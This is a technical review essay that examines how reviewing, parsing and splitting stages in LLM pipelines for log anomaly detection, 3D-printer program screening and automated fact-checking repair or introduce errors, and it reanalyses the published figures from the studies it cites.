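A reviewing agent does damage when it changes right answers to wrong ones, which the researchers say made up less than 2% of changes. Their results imply a much higher share in at least one case. When gpt-4.1 reviewed its GPQA answers, it made 126 changes over three runs, and about 43 of them ended in a right answer. Accuracy still fell by two points, so it must have spoiled at least about as many answers as it corrected, or roughly a third or more of the changes. The published rates count harmful changes together with harmless ones, which makes them a poor guide to whether a reviewing stage is worth having.

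Models differ widely in how often they change an answer. In both debate and self-correction, gpt-4.1 did so roughly four to eight times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same benchmark. Swapping the model in a reviewing stage may therefore make the reviewer change answers much more or less often, even with the same prompt. The researchers had turned off Gemini's extended reasoning, so it may behave differently in normal use.

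When a detector can answer only "normal" or "fault", every change to its answer either corrects an error or introduces one. Accuracy therefore falls whenever more than half of the changes introduce errors. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) reports a similar measure for judgments of whether a text's source supports it. When a panel of debating agents gave a different label from a reference model, the panel was right in 54.3% of cases on one dataset, 50.2% on another and 29.6% on a third. Some of the variation may come from the choice of reference model, since changing it reversed several of the paper's comparisons between panels and single models.

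### Harm separates good reviewers from bad ones

Methods that repair similar numbers of errors can differ greatly in the number they introduce. *HCP-MAD* (2026) compares ordinary debate with its own method on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Ordinary debate repaired 33% of the answers that began wrong and the new method repaired 34%, but ordinary debate spoiled 18% of the answers that began right, compared with 1.4% for the new method. These percentages are calculated from the published figures, which are shares of all answers. As a result, ordinary debate lowered accuracy by 8.7 points, while the new method raised it by 5.3.

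*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) found much the same in a task closer to parsing, in which a model translates text into formal logic or a planning language and a later stage looks for mistakes and repairs them. When a language model diagnosed the mistakes, the repair stage spoiled 1,006 of 8,559 correct translations (11.8%), more than it fixed. When a deterministic procedure diagnosed them, the repair stage spoiled 110 of 8,528 (1.3%). On one logic benchmark, the two methods fixed almost the same share of all translations (12.7% and 13.2%), but the repair stage spoiled 7.7% of the correct ones with model diagnosis and 1.3% with deterministic diagnosis. This supports using ordinary code to find parsing errors wherever rules can define a correct parse, even if a model then makes the repair.

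Giving a reviewer more material can lead it to spoil more correct answers. Reitich asked Llama 3.2 to revise 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them, and 100 when the prompt also included material written by another model. The experiment included no faulty programs, so it could not show whether the same material would have helped to repair them.

A reviewer can also have a low harm rate because it rarely changes anything. In another of Reitich's experiments, a judge model chose among four answers to each of 200 problems. It kept the original answer 79% of the time when that answer was listed first, but only 28% of the time after a program shuffled the list. Its estimated harm rate rose from 1.7% to 8.4%, and its repair rate rose from 26% to 35%. Much of the judge's apparent caution came from favoring whichever answer was listed first. A pipeline that always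 shows a reviewer the upstream answer first could make the reviewer seem cautious for the same reason.

Asking agents to be more careful may not help them keep correct answers. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) tested a prompt that told debating agents they would earn a payoff for each correct answer. The prompt did not significantly reduce the number of correct answers they abandoned, and in many cases the number increased.

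### The 17-fold error amplification figure

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of multi-agent system in 260 configurations on six benchmarks. They report that "independent" systems amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, while "centralized" ones, in which a coordinating agent assembles the others' work, amplify them by a factor of 4.4. These figures cannot refer to the number of extra wrong answers.

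One passage of the paper defines error amplification as a system's probability of failure divided by a single agent's. But single agents succeeded on 46.6% of tasks and failed on 53.4%, so even a system that always failed would have a ratio of only 1.9. Independent systems succeeded on 37.0%, which gives a ratio of about 1.2, and centralized systems on 46.3%, which gives about 1.0. The paper also reports a 4.6% increase in independent systems' factual error rate.

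The current version of the paper describes 17.2 and 4.4 as "trace-level" factors derived from an analysis of the tokens in execution traces. They describe what happened inside the runs, not how often the final result was wrong. The paper also uses one fixed value for each type of system on all six benchmarks, so the factors cannot show how amplification varies between tasks.

*Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, an article on Google's research site (Kim and Liu, 2026), describes the 17.2-fold figure differently again, as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. Such a rate could not exceed 100%. Independent agents also do not pass mistakes along a chain, because they work in parallel without communicating and a final step combines their outputs. Even so, Nilayam and colleagues cite the figure to support their claim that adding agents does not help.

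In the study's statistical model, fitted to all 260 configurations, the factor had no significant effect on performance by itself (p = 0.658). It appeared to matter more where single agents were already accurate, but that result was not significant after correction for testing many predictors. There is no good reason to use either 17.2 or 4.4 to estimate how many errors a parsing pipeline would produce.

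Centralized multi-agent systems scored about 81% higher than single agents on financial analysis, where agents can work on separate parts of a question. On a Minecraft planning task, where each action changes what is possible next, every multi-agent system did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Handoff errors may not account for the whole loss, because all the systems had the same total computing budget, which left each agent in a team with less to work with.

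Kim and colleagues found that extra agents bring diminishing returns once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks, and of their results, this one held up best under statistical checks. The break-even condition for repair and harm suggests a similar pattern, but they did not count repairs and harms separately, so their data cannot show whether the balance between the two causes the diminishing returns.

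## Evidence from log analysis and 3D-printer programs

Log analysis and the screening of 3D-printer programs both have a true parsing stage followed by detection, unlike most of the tasks in the studies of repair and harm. In log analysis, the parser's score often doesn't predict the detector's.

### How researchers score a log parser

*Grouping accuracy* (GA) is the share of messages that a parser puts in exactly the right group, whatever template it writes for that group. *Parsing accuracy* (PA) is the share whose template matches the correct one exactly. Both count messages, so a parser can score well by handling a few very frequent kinds of message correctly. *A Story About Cohesion and Separation* (Qin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also describes FGA and FTA, which score grouping and templates but give a rare template as much weight as a common one.

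None of these measures considers which mistakes matter to the detector. Suppose a log has 1,000 messages, of which 300 record logins, ten report that a disk test passed and ten that it failed. Three imaginary parsers handle the other 680 messages perfectly but make these mistakes:

| Parser | Mistake | GA | PA | Consequence for a detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Writes "disk test *" for both results | 98% | 98% | Cannot tell a failed test from a passed one |
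| B | Writes "user * logged * from *", losing the word "in" | 100% | 70% | Probably none |
| C | Keeps the name, as in "user anna logged in from *" | 70% | 70% | May treat a new user's login as a new kind of event |

Parser A has the highest parsing accuracy and is the only one that hides a fault. Parsers B and C are equally accurate, but only C's mistakes are likely to cause false alarms.

The scores also depend on who wrote the correct templates. Qin and colleagues scored parsers against four versions of the templates, and one parser's PA on logs from the cloud software OpenStack ranged from about 0.44 to 0.96. The versions differ partly because researchers disagree about which words are variables. For example, one correction rule merges two login templates that end in "user=test" and "user=guest". Whether a detector needs to distinguish the two depends on the system, so no general rule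 can determine whether to merge them.

### Does a better parser give better detection?

Detection studies usually report F1, the harmonic mean of *precision* (P, the share of alarms that are real) and *recall* (R, the share of real anomalies that raise an alarm). F1 is 2PR/(P + R), so a detector scores well only if both are high.

The 2023 paper *Impact of Log Parsing on Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection* tested seven detectors on the output of 13 parsers. None of the detectors was a large language model, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers took the correct templates from the software's source code, which avoided disputes about labels. The table shows the results for HDFS, a distributed file system. The correlations compare the ranking of the parsers with the ranking of the F1 scores, and a correlation of 1 would mean that a better parser always gave better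 detection. The last two columns are from a second experiment, described below.

| Detector | Correlation with GA | With PA | With FTA | Average F1, logs distinguishable | Average F1, not distinguishable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLog | −0.17 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| LogAnomaly | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| LogRobust | 0.22 | −0.13 | −0.16 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Convolutional network | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
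| PLELog | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Support vector machine | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Random forest | 0.12 | 0.21 | −0.06 | 0.89 | 0.62 |

The researchers correctly conclude that parsing accuracy and detection are not strongly correlated, counting 0.7 and above as strong. But 17 of the 21 correlations are positive and five exceed 0.5, so parsing accuracy is a weak guide to detection, and a moderate one for some detectors.

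Two parsers with almost the same GA (0.37 and 0.40) gave DeepLog F1 scores of 0.73 and 0.10, because they had parsed different messages correctly. The study's opposite example, which uses logs from the data-processing system Hadoop, is less convincing because the test set contained only 11 logs, ten of them abnormal. Parsers with GA of 0.12 and 0.77 gave DeepLog the same F1, but DeepLog labelled all 11 logs abnormal. A detector that labelled every log abnormal without reading it would have scored the same, so this example shows nothing about parsing.

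### Keeping normal and abnormal logs apart

The study argues that distinguishability matters more than accuracy. A parser's output is distinguishable if the parser never turns a normal log and an abnormal log into the same sequence of templates. In the example above, parser A can fail this test, while parsers B and C pass it.

To measure the effect, the researchers created a distinguishable and an indistinguishable version of each parser's output. They usually started with the distinguishable version and merged its most frequent templates until at least one normal log matched an abnormal one. Average F1 fell for every detector, by 0.04 to 0.41 on HDFS.

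These drops probably overstate how much distinguishability matters. A single normal log that matches an abnormal one is enough to make the output indistinguishable, but merging the busiest templates also removes information from many other logs. Four parsers allow a comparison with smaller changes to the data, because their HDFS output was already indistinguishable. The researchers removed the normal logs that matched abnormal ones, between two and nine out of 15,026 for each parser. With the parser LFA, removing two logs raised DeepLog's F1 from 0.69 to 0.80. DeepLog learns which template normally comes next, so two normal logs that looked like faults may have led it to accept a whole group of faults.

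Distinguishability alone, however, is not enough for detection. A parser that gave every message its own template would distinguish all the logs, but a detector could learn nothing general from them. The parser LogCluster came close to this on HDFS, producing 39,998 templates where the correct number was 26. The best F1 that DeepLog reached with those templates was 0.26.

### Fewer false alarms from a better parser

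Shetaia and Kauffman (2026), in *DeepParse*, report a case where better parsing did improve detection. Their system has a language model read 50 sample lines and write search patterns for the parts that vary. The rule-based parser Drain then applies those patterns to the whole log, so identical lines always receive the same template. They compared this with ordinary Drain on an industrial partner's logs, using the same detector, LogBERT, each time:

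| Logs | Parser | PA | F1 | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Drain | 0.89 | 0.912 | 147 |
| Authentication | DeepParse | 0.98 | 0.947 | 96 |
| Configuration | Drain | 0.85 | 0.901 | 211 |
| Configuration | DeepParse | 0.97 | 0.939 | 123 |

The improvement is compatible with the weak correlations because the two studies made different comparisons. The 2023 experiment compared parsers that made many kinds of mistakes, some harmful and some not. Shetaia and Kauffman replaced one parser with a version that corrects the mistake that parser C makes. When they inspected 50 of the false alarms that occurred with Drain, they attributed 68% to variables left in the templates. Those templates were new to LogBERT, so it flagged them. DeepParse reduced the number of templates by 38%.

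Distinguishability cannot explain this gain, since Drain's surplus templates already separated logs too much. A parser can therefore make a fault look normal by removing too much detail, or make normal events look new by removing too little. PA counts both errors but doesn't distinguish between them or measure whether the detector is sensitive to them.

The case study is small, covering one detector and two kinds of logs, and Shetaia and Kauffman labelled the anomalies themselves. Their explanation accounts for 68% of the 147 daily false alarms on the authentication logs, or about 100, but DeepParse reduced the total by only 51. Either DeepParse still left some variables in place or it introduced new false alarms.

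Other experiments suggest that parsing errors can reduce accuracy, at least on logs more varied than those from HDFS. When Le and Zhang corrected wrongly parsed templates from the Blue Gene/L supercomputer's logs, F1 improved by an average of 25% for one detector and 29% for another. Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection*, tested a fixed detector with four parser configurations on the same computer's logs. Its average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for ranking abnormal periods above normal ones, varied by 0.124.

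The choice of test data made a bigger difference. With one parser, the same detector scored 0.992 when Xiao and colleagues split the logs at random and 0.676 when they trained it on earlier logs and tested it on later ones. Of the 2,746 templates, 1,222 first appeared in the later period. A builder who tests a pipeline on a random sample of old logs may conclude that the parser hardly matters because the detector has already seen nearly everything in it.

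On some benchmarks, a parser can also make many mistakes before a fault looks normal, because normal and abnormal logs share few templates. *A layered architecture for log analysis in complex IT systems* (2025) reports very little such overlap in three standard datasets and concludes that template-based methods should do very well on all three.

### Template numbers, template text and raw text

A detector's accuracy also depends on the form in which it receives a template, and many older detectors receive only an identifying number. Le and Zhang gave one detector the Blue Gene/L logs in three forms. Its F1 was 0.46 with template numbers, 0.90 with the text of the same templates and 0.98 with the raw messages. Most of the loss therefore came from discarding the templates' wording rather than from parsing errors. With numbers alone, the detector found only 30% of the anomalies, probably because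 it cannot infer anything about an event from a new number.

The last increase, from 0.90 to 0.98, may overstate the harm from parsing because the raw version also used message headers, which the templates appear to have lacked. These headers include a severity level. On HDFS, where parsing is easy, the three scores were 0.96, 0.96 and 0.98.

According to *Towards Understanding LLM-Based Log Anomaly Detection* (2026), recent detectors use language models to capture meaning and context in log text that older template-based methods can lose. A parsing agent that passes on readable text should likewise lose less of this information than one that passes on only a category number, and people can inspect its output more easily.

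### A parsing error that affects only the report

Parsing can also make the explanation worse without affecting detection. *OCR-APT* (Aly, Mansour and Youssef, 2025) describes a system that investigates long-running, stealthy cyberattacks. Software converts a computer's audit records into a graph of programs, files and network connections. A neural network finds suspicious parts of the graph, and a language model writes a report on the attack.

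Reports written by GPT-4o-mini covered 28 of the 37 attack stages on six computers. Aly and colleagues blame log parsing for most of the gaps in one of their two datasets, but only two of the nine missed stages were in that dataset. They say the second dataset had gaps because the system did not read network traffic, which it would have needed to detect movement between computers, and because some of the attackers' files stayed inactive.

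The two stages in the first dataset were missed after parsing lost the attributes of programs on one computer and of files on another. The detector's recall on both was still 1.00, because it deliberately ignores details such as file paths, which attackers can change. The report writer needs those details to describe what happened. Evaluating only the verdicts would not have revealed the problem with the parser.

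The system checks the suspicious items that the language model extracts and deletes any that do not appear in the source material. This check can remove an invented file name but cannot restore a missing one. The writer can also retrieve more of the graph, and on one computer it found a malicious program and the attackers' server, both of which the detector had missed. It can repair the detector's omissions but not the parser's, because it retrieves from the parsed graph rather than the raw records.

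### From a printer program to a verdict

The printer system that Eslaminia and colleagues built has fewer fields than a log parser, but they contain numbers and units. Ordinary code first shortens the printer program, keeping only its configuration, its start-up commands, the first three layers and the last. The agent that extracts the settings (the extractor) leaves a field blank if its information is missing, and code converts units where necessary. The agent that reads the manuals (the reference builder) runs once for each combination of printer and plastic.

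In the *deviation table*, if v is the extracted value and the recommended range runs from l to u, the deviation is

Δ = l − v if v is below the range, 0 if it is inside, and v − u if it is above

The table also gives the direction of the deviation and its relative size, Δ/(u − l), which makes different settings comparable. The judge then labels the program as sound or predicts one of four defects: too little plastic, too much plastic, warping or stringing (unwanted threads of plastic). It also writes the rationale, so detection and explanation happen in one call.

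Suppose a program pulls the plastic back at 900 millimeters per minute between moves, which is 15 millimeters per second, and the manual recommends 25 to 45. These numbers are invented. The deviation is 25 − 15 = 10, and the range is 20 wide, so the relative deviation is 0.5. Pulling back too slowly can cause stringing. The first line below is the correct row, and the others show how an upstream mistake would change it:

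| What happens | Value (mm/s) | Range | Deviation | Relative | Direction | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 15 | 25–45 | 10 | 0.5 | Below | Stringing |
| Extractor copies another setting | 35 | 25–45 | 0 | 0 | In range | Sound |
| Unit conversion fails | 900 | 25–45 | 855 | 42.75 | Above | Wrong defect, unless the judge distrusts the row |
| Reference builder misreads the manual | 15 | 10–45 | 0 | 0 | In range | Sound |
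| Extractor leaves the field blank | None | 25–45 | No row | No row | No row | Sound |

An inspector who read only the table would probably notice the 900 because it is absurdly fast. The other mistakes look normal. The inspector would have to compare the extractor's list with the program to find the copied setting, and compare the reference list with the manual to find the wrong range. The wrong range would do more harm because it would affect every program for that printer and plastic. A blank field is easy to overlook in the table because it produces no row.

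The judge could catch the extractor's mistakes because it also sees the program, but it sees only the shortened version. Shortening the program would remove a harmful command in layer 50 of a 100-layer print before any agent saw it, and an inspector could find the command only in the original file. This is a serious gap because Eslaminia and colleagues give malicious edits as one reason to screen programs.

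### Testing the extractor and choosing the models

On the 20 programs with hand-recorded values for 18 settings each, GPT-5.4-mini got 94.4% of the values right within a set tolerance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 93.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash got 91.1%. Even the best model got 20 of the 360 values wrong, an average of one per program. At that rate, if errors were independent, about 36% of programs would have all 18 values right. Every model gave a number for every setting, so the errors were all wrong numbers, which are harder to notice than blanks.

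Eslaminia and colleagues then used GPT-5.4-mini as the extractor and tried all nine combinations of the three models as reference builder and judge on 40 programs. Accuracy ranged from 65% to 87.5%. It averaged 85.8% with Gemini as judge, 82.5% with Claude and 72.5% with GPT. Changing the reference builder moved the average by less than three points. They conclude that judgment is the most influential stage.

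This conclusion goes too far, because all these tests used the same extractor. The averages also hide an interaction between the judge and the model that built the reference list. With GPT as judge, accuracy was 77.5% when Claude built the list and 65% when Gemini did. The best combination led the next three by 2.5 points, which is only one program out of 40.

### The final test

On all 200 programs, the best combination, with Gemini as both reference builder and judge, was right 87.5% of the time. The best single-call baseline, also Gemini, was right 59.5% of the time. The 200 programs in this final test include the 40 screening programs that the researchers had used to choose the models.

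The overlap appears to have made no difference. If the system gave the same verdicts both times, it was right on 35 of the 40 screening programs and 140 of the 160 new ones, or 87.5% of each group. The baseline was right on 23 of the 40 and 96 of the 160, or 60% of the new programs. Eslaminia and colleagues set the models' randomness to zero, so the verdicts should have changed little between runs.

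A larger problem is that the single call received only the shortened program. The pipeline also had the manuals' recommended ranges, which early tests had shown can differ from the ranges models suggest from memory. The 28-point gain therefore combines the effects of extra information, arithmetic by ordinary code and separate stages. Eslaminia and colleagues attribute it to splitting the task, but to support that claim they would need to test a single call with access to the manuals. In the mathematics experiments by Bu and colleagues, where both designs had the same information, the single call usually did better.

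### False alarms on sound parts

The system rarely missed a defect, but it often rejected sound parts. In the screening test, the best combination recognized only four of the eight sound parts, and one combination recognized none. Eslaminia and colleagues report that most of the system's 25 errors in the final test were also false alarms. If 20 were false alarms, the system rejected half of the 40 sound parts in that test. Separate stages may not be the cause, since the single Gemini call recognized even fewer sound parts. Peng and colleagues found a similar tendency in log analysis, where smaller language models labelled nearly all events as abnormal.

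Eslaminia and colleagues defend this caution by arguing that a false alarm only leads to a review, while a missed defect wastes material and machine time. That is reasonable if defects are common, and 80% of the parts in their collection were defective. But if a workshop screened 1,000 programs, 50 of them harmful, and the system caught all 50 but rejected half of the sound ones, it would raise 525 alarms, fewer than one in ten of them justified. Operators might soon stop reading them. The false-alarm rate in practice could be lower, because the collection deliberately included sound parts with unusual settings.

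### Traceable errors that nobody traced

Eslaminia and colleagues' system keeps the outputs needed to trace an error to the stage where it began, but their analysis groups errors by defect, printer and plastic, not by stage. The analysis doesn't show how many of the 25 wrong verdicts began with a misread setting, or how often the judge reached the right verdict despite one.

The 20 programs with hand-recorded settings already made a first test possible. It would replace the extractor's list with the correct values, rebuild the deviation table and run the judge again. If a wrong verdict became right, that would suggest that extraction caused the error. If a right verdict stayed right, that would show that the extractor's mistakes had not changed the verdict in that case.

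## Evidence from fact-checking pipelines

Automated fact-checking is well suited to tracing errors because many of its benchmarks include both the right verdict on a claim and the passages that establish it. A typical system splits a claim into *sub-claims*, retrieves evidence, gives a verdict and writes a justification. Splitting corresponds to parsing, the verdict to detection and the justification to explanation. Retrieval is an additional stage because a fact-checker has to find its evidence, whereas a log parser already has the log.

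### How a bad split produces a wrong verdict

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot's statement that the footballer Mauro Icardi plays for the Turkish club Galatasaray on loan from "Paris Saint-Germain and the Argentina national team". The clumsy sentence presumably means that he plays for both Galatasaray and Argentina. The splitting model produced three sub-claims: that Icardi plays as a striker for Galatasaray, that he is on loan from Paris Saint-Germain, and that he is on loan from the Argentina national team.

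National teams don't lend players, so there was no reason to check the last sub-claim, but the verifying model accepted it. Because all three sub-claims passed, the system marked the whole statement as supported, although the benchmark's label was "not supported". The splitting model produced the absurd sub-claim, though Magomere and colleagues attribute the error to the verifier's lack of football knowledge. The verifier received the sub-claim without the original sentence, so it could not detect that "and" had another reading.

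A split can also lose the connection between two facts. Trinh, Nguyen and Hy (2025), in *Towards Robust Fact-Checking*, illustrate their splitting agent with the claim that a sumo wrestler committed match-fixing, "ending his career in 2011". The agent lists his occupation, the match-fixing, and the start and end of his career, but no sub-claim links the match-fixing to the end of his career. If the wrestler had fixed matches but retired because of an injury, all four sub-claims would be true and the original claim false. A better split puts the link in its own sub-claim. In an example from *VeriTrail* (2025), one sub-claim covers a company's purchase of two startups and another covers the purpose of the purchase. The splitting agent in *TRUST Agents* (2026) also returns a logical formula that connects the sub-claims. Neither method guarantees a sound split, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal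 methods for fact-checking, found no criterion under which splitting a claim preserves its truth.

Splitting too finely causes a different problem when a system accepts a claim only if every sub-claim passes, because each added sub-claim is another chance to reject a true claim. If each true sub-claim independently passes 95% of the time, a true claim with three sub-claims passes 86% of the time, but one with eleven passes only 57% of the time. Magomere and colleagues compared two existing prompts for the same splitting model on sentences written by ChatGPT. One produced about 11 sub-claims per sentence and an F1 of 73.7%, and the other produced about three and an F1 of 82.8%. The prompts differed in other ways too, so the number of sub-claims may not explain the whole gap.

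Most bad splits may be harmless. *VetScore* (2026) inspected 120 splits of answers to veterinary questions and found problems in 11, five of which slightly changed the meaning. Correcting them moved the scores by an average of only 0.006 across all 120. Splitting can also expose an error that is missed when a claim is judged whole. In an example from *CREDENCE* (2026), a claim makes two true statements about the effects of a gene variant and falsely adds that the variant causes nerve cells to degenerate. The system accepted the claim when judging it whole but rejected it after isolating the false part.

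### When splitting helps

Hu, Long and Wang (2024) point out in *Decomposition Dilemmas* that earlier studies disagree about whether splitting claims improves accuracy. In *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting barely changed GPT-4's results and multiplied the cost by two to four. In *QuanTemp* (2024), it raised F1 on numerical claims by 31.6%.

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, argue that the result depends on two things: whether each sub-claim comes with its own evidence, and whether the system's labels for the sub-claims are right. They split 399 rumours from Twitter into 1,169 sub-claims. Human annotators labelled each sub-claim true, false or unverified and marked the passages that justified the label. The model Qwen3-14B then judged the original claims. Without splitting, its F1 was 0.564. With splitting, it was:

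| Labels attached to the sub-claims | All the claim's evidence, repeated for each sub-claim | Only the evidence for that sub-claim |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.587 | 0.627 |
| None | 0.581 | 0.549 |
| Predicted by Qwen3-14B | 0.434 | 0.596 |
| Predicted by a graph neural network | 0.442 | 0.584 |

The best result required both correct labels and separate evidence. Separate evidence without labels did worse than no splitting, so alignment is not the only bottleneck, although the paper's title suggests it is. The gain was also modest, given that the model received the right answer to every part of the question.

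Wrong labels did the most damage when the model also had to search through all the evidence for each sub-claim, and predicted labels then gave much worse results than no labels. The scores for predicted labels seem to come from a smaller test set than the others, so small differences in the table mean little, but this one is large. On two other datasets, which had neither labels nor separate evidence for the sub-claims, splitting claims lowered F1 from 0.755 to 0.688 and from 0.737 to 0.725. Only the larger drop was statistically significant.

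Akhter and colleagues also conclude that abstaining is safer for a model than guessing. The graph network labeled 35% of sub-claims "unverified", compared with 16% for Qwen. But its labels did not lead to clearly better verdicts in either column, and with separate evidence its results varied far more between runs. The network's F1 on sub-claims was 11 points lower than Qwen's, yet its labels were almost as useful, so accuracy on sub-claims can be a poor predictor of the final result.

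In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) tested a more rigid split, in which a model had to find evidence separately for the who, what, when, where, why and how of a claim. Gemma2-9B's accuracy on FEVER, a set of claims based on Wikipedia, fell from 88.7% to 61.1%. Adding a step that checked the evidence against the full claim raised it to 78.7%. Across the ten combinations of model and dataset in which splitting had lowered accuracy, this step recovered about half the loss.

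With Llama3.1-8B on FEVER, splitting also made verdicts easier to verify but less accurate. The share of "supported" verdicts whose cited passage supported the claim rose from 47.8% to 59.5%, according to an automatic check, while accuracy fell from 81.7% to 69.0%. A builder may therefore have to choose between inspectability and accuracy.

### Separating retrieval errors from judgement errors

A fact-checking system may give a wrong verdict because it failed to find the evidence or because it misinterpreted evidence it had. To distinguish the two, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, stored the *evidence packet*, up to eight passages given to the judge (the model that produces the verdict), and compared each packet with the passages that the benchmark's annotators had marked as evidence. The judge received the original claim and the source passages,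 not another agent's summary, so an error in splitting the claim could not reach it directly.

Pavlíček and colleagues used 293 claims from FEVER, its harder successor FEVER 2.0, and AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims with evidence from the web. The judge was a small model, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters. They first gave the system small collections that contained little besides the annotated evidence, then full collections, including 20.8 million Wikipedia passages. They compared searches by keyword, by meaning and by both, and several ways of controlling the search. The simplest was a single search with the claim as the query. Other methods involved having the model judge whether the evidence was sufficient, planning a list of questions, using each answer to form the next question, or letting an agent choose its own searches.

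In the small collections, a single combined search put the complete evidence into the packet for 226 of the 228 claims that had annotated evidence. The system still gave 62 wrong answers on those 228 claims:

| What happened in each wrong answer | Small collections | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| The collection lacked some of the evidence | 0 | 37 |
| The search missed evidence in the collection | 0 | 28 |
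| The search found it, but the packet omitted some | 2 | 3 |
| The run failed | 4 | 2 |
| The packet was complete, but the verdict was wrong | 56 | 20 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

With small collections, the evidence was complete in 90% of the errors, so a better search could have prevented few of them. With full collections, it was complete in 22% of the errors. The two figures are not directly comparable because "complete" had two meanings for AVeriTeC. In the small collections it meant that the packet held the annotators' answers, but in the full ones it meant only that the packet held some passage from every cited page.

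The definition stayed the same for the Wikipedia claims, which produced 27 errors with each kind of collection. The packet was complete in 23 of these errors with the small collections. With the full collection, it was complete in at least 14, because AVeriTeC had only six complete packets and so accounts for at most six of the 20 errors with complete packets. Misjudgement therefore remained a major source of error even when the evidence was hard to find.

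The system was also overconfident more often with the full Wikipedia collection, at least by the benchmark's standard. Annotators had labelled 65 of the Wikipedia claims as lacking enough evidence for a verdict. The system agreed on 49 of them with the small collections but on only 14 with the full one. In the full collection it could find pages on the same subject, and it usually gave a firm verdict. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether the evidence justified any of those verdicts.

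In the small collections, more elaborate searching multiplied the number of model calls by two to nine without a consistent gain, as expected when one search already finds almost everything. In the full collections, accuracy with a single search was 17 to 29 points lower, and no other method recovered the loss. A stronger model might search better. Some of the differences between methods were also noise. When the researchers sent the judge the same 293 requests again, 20 verdicts changed. Finding the cause of an error by replaying a stored run therefore requires several replays.

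### A verdict that contradicted its own evidence

One FEVER claim states that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search returned a sentence stating that the holiday honours those contributions. The judge marked the passage as refuting the claim and reasoned that the claim was false, but entered "supported" in the verdict field. A gate found no supporting passage for this verdict and changed it to "not enough information".

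The retrieval and reasoning were right, and the gate correctly detected an inconsistency, but the final answer was wrong. Someone who saw only that answer would probably conclude that the search had failed or that the judge was too cautious. The same contradiction occurred in five claims in the small collections, and in all five the judge's assessments of the passages supported the correct verdict.

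Pavlíček and colleagues gave fixed packets to ten models and found 27 cases, spread across eight of the models, in which the verdict contradicted the passage assessments. The assessments pointed to the right verdict in 19 of the 27. Automatically replacing the verdict with the one the assessments supported would therefore have introduced or kept some errors, so it seems safer to ask the judge to resolve the contradiction or to send the case to a person.

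Gates caused other errors too. The system wrongly answered "not enough information" for 33 claims whose packets were complete. The judge had abstained on 15 of these, and a gate had overruled it on the other 18. Across all 293 claims, the gates made 10 of 220 right verdicts wrong (4.5%) and corrected 5 of 68 wrong ones (7.4%). With that many right verdicts to begin with, the gates would have raised accuracy only if the second rate had been more than 3.2 times the first, and it was 1.6 times.

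A gate that checked who had said what caused most of the damage. It withheld ten verdicts, seven of which were right. Words on a list of reporting verbs triggered the gate, so it reviewed a claim that "35% of revenue goes to states" because the noun "states" matched a verb on the list. The bug is easy to fix, but it did not show in the final scores. The researchers could see it only because they recorded each verdict before and after the gates.

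Some of the judge's 15 abstentions are arguably not errors. In one, it did not treat a passage calling a film science fiction as enough to show that the film was not horror. A complete packet contains the evidence the annotators considered sufficient, but a cautious judge may reasonably require more. The researchers also used all 293 claims while developing the system, so its accuracy on new claims could differ.

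### Do stage scores predict the verdict?

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, had 16 models perform every stage of the task on claims from two benchmarks. Four language models compared pairs of outputs and chose the better one, and the researchers turned these choices into ratings like those of chess players. The models are now old, so the relationship between the columns matters more than who won:

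| Model | Rank for splitting | Rank for evidence | Overall rank | Verdicts correct | Rank for verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 65.0% | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 55.1% | 9 (tied) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 4 | 4 | 66.5% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 44.3% | 15 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15 | 12 | 12 | 60.9% | 5 |

Across all 16 models, the rank correlation between stage ratings and correct verdicts was 0.56 for splitting and 0.68 for evidence. Stage ratings therefore moderately predict which models give better verdicts, with large exceptions. They can't show whether splitting a particular claim better leads to a better verdict on it.

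Lin and colleagues rightly conclude that accuracy alone gives an incomplete picture of a model's ability, but their ratings also have problems. All 16 models rank in the same order for evidence as they do overall, which suggests that the judging models were not measuring separate skills. The judges may have favoured a polished style at every stage, or a good split may have improved every later stage. Their combined vote agreed with human experts on 75% of a sample of 100 comparisons.

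One of the paper's examples shows how a stage evaluation can reward a bad split of a claim into sub-claims. The claim is that the goalkeeper Peter Schmeichel won an award in 1992 and 1993, but that people still debate whether those were his best years. GPT-4o added a sub-claim about whether family ties influence careers in sport, although the claim did not mention career choices. It found no evidence for this sub-claim and rejected the whole claim. This matched the benchmark's label, and the judging models preferred GPT-4o's answer to o3's. The label is doubtful, because a program had generated the claim from one that said Schmeichel had not won the award, whereas the new version says he did.

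### What a system paper leaves out

Trinh and colleagues' system has four agents, which split the claim, write search queries, collect evidence and give a verdict with an explanation. They report that, with GPT-4o-mini, it beat four simpler methods in six of seven settings and improved F1 by 12.3%. Their table shows it ahead in only five settings, with an average F1 across all seven about 6% higher than that of the strongest alternative. They used only 100 claims from each dataset and divided two datasets into three settings each, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

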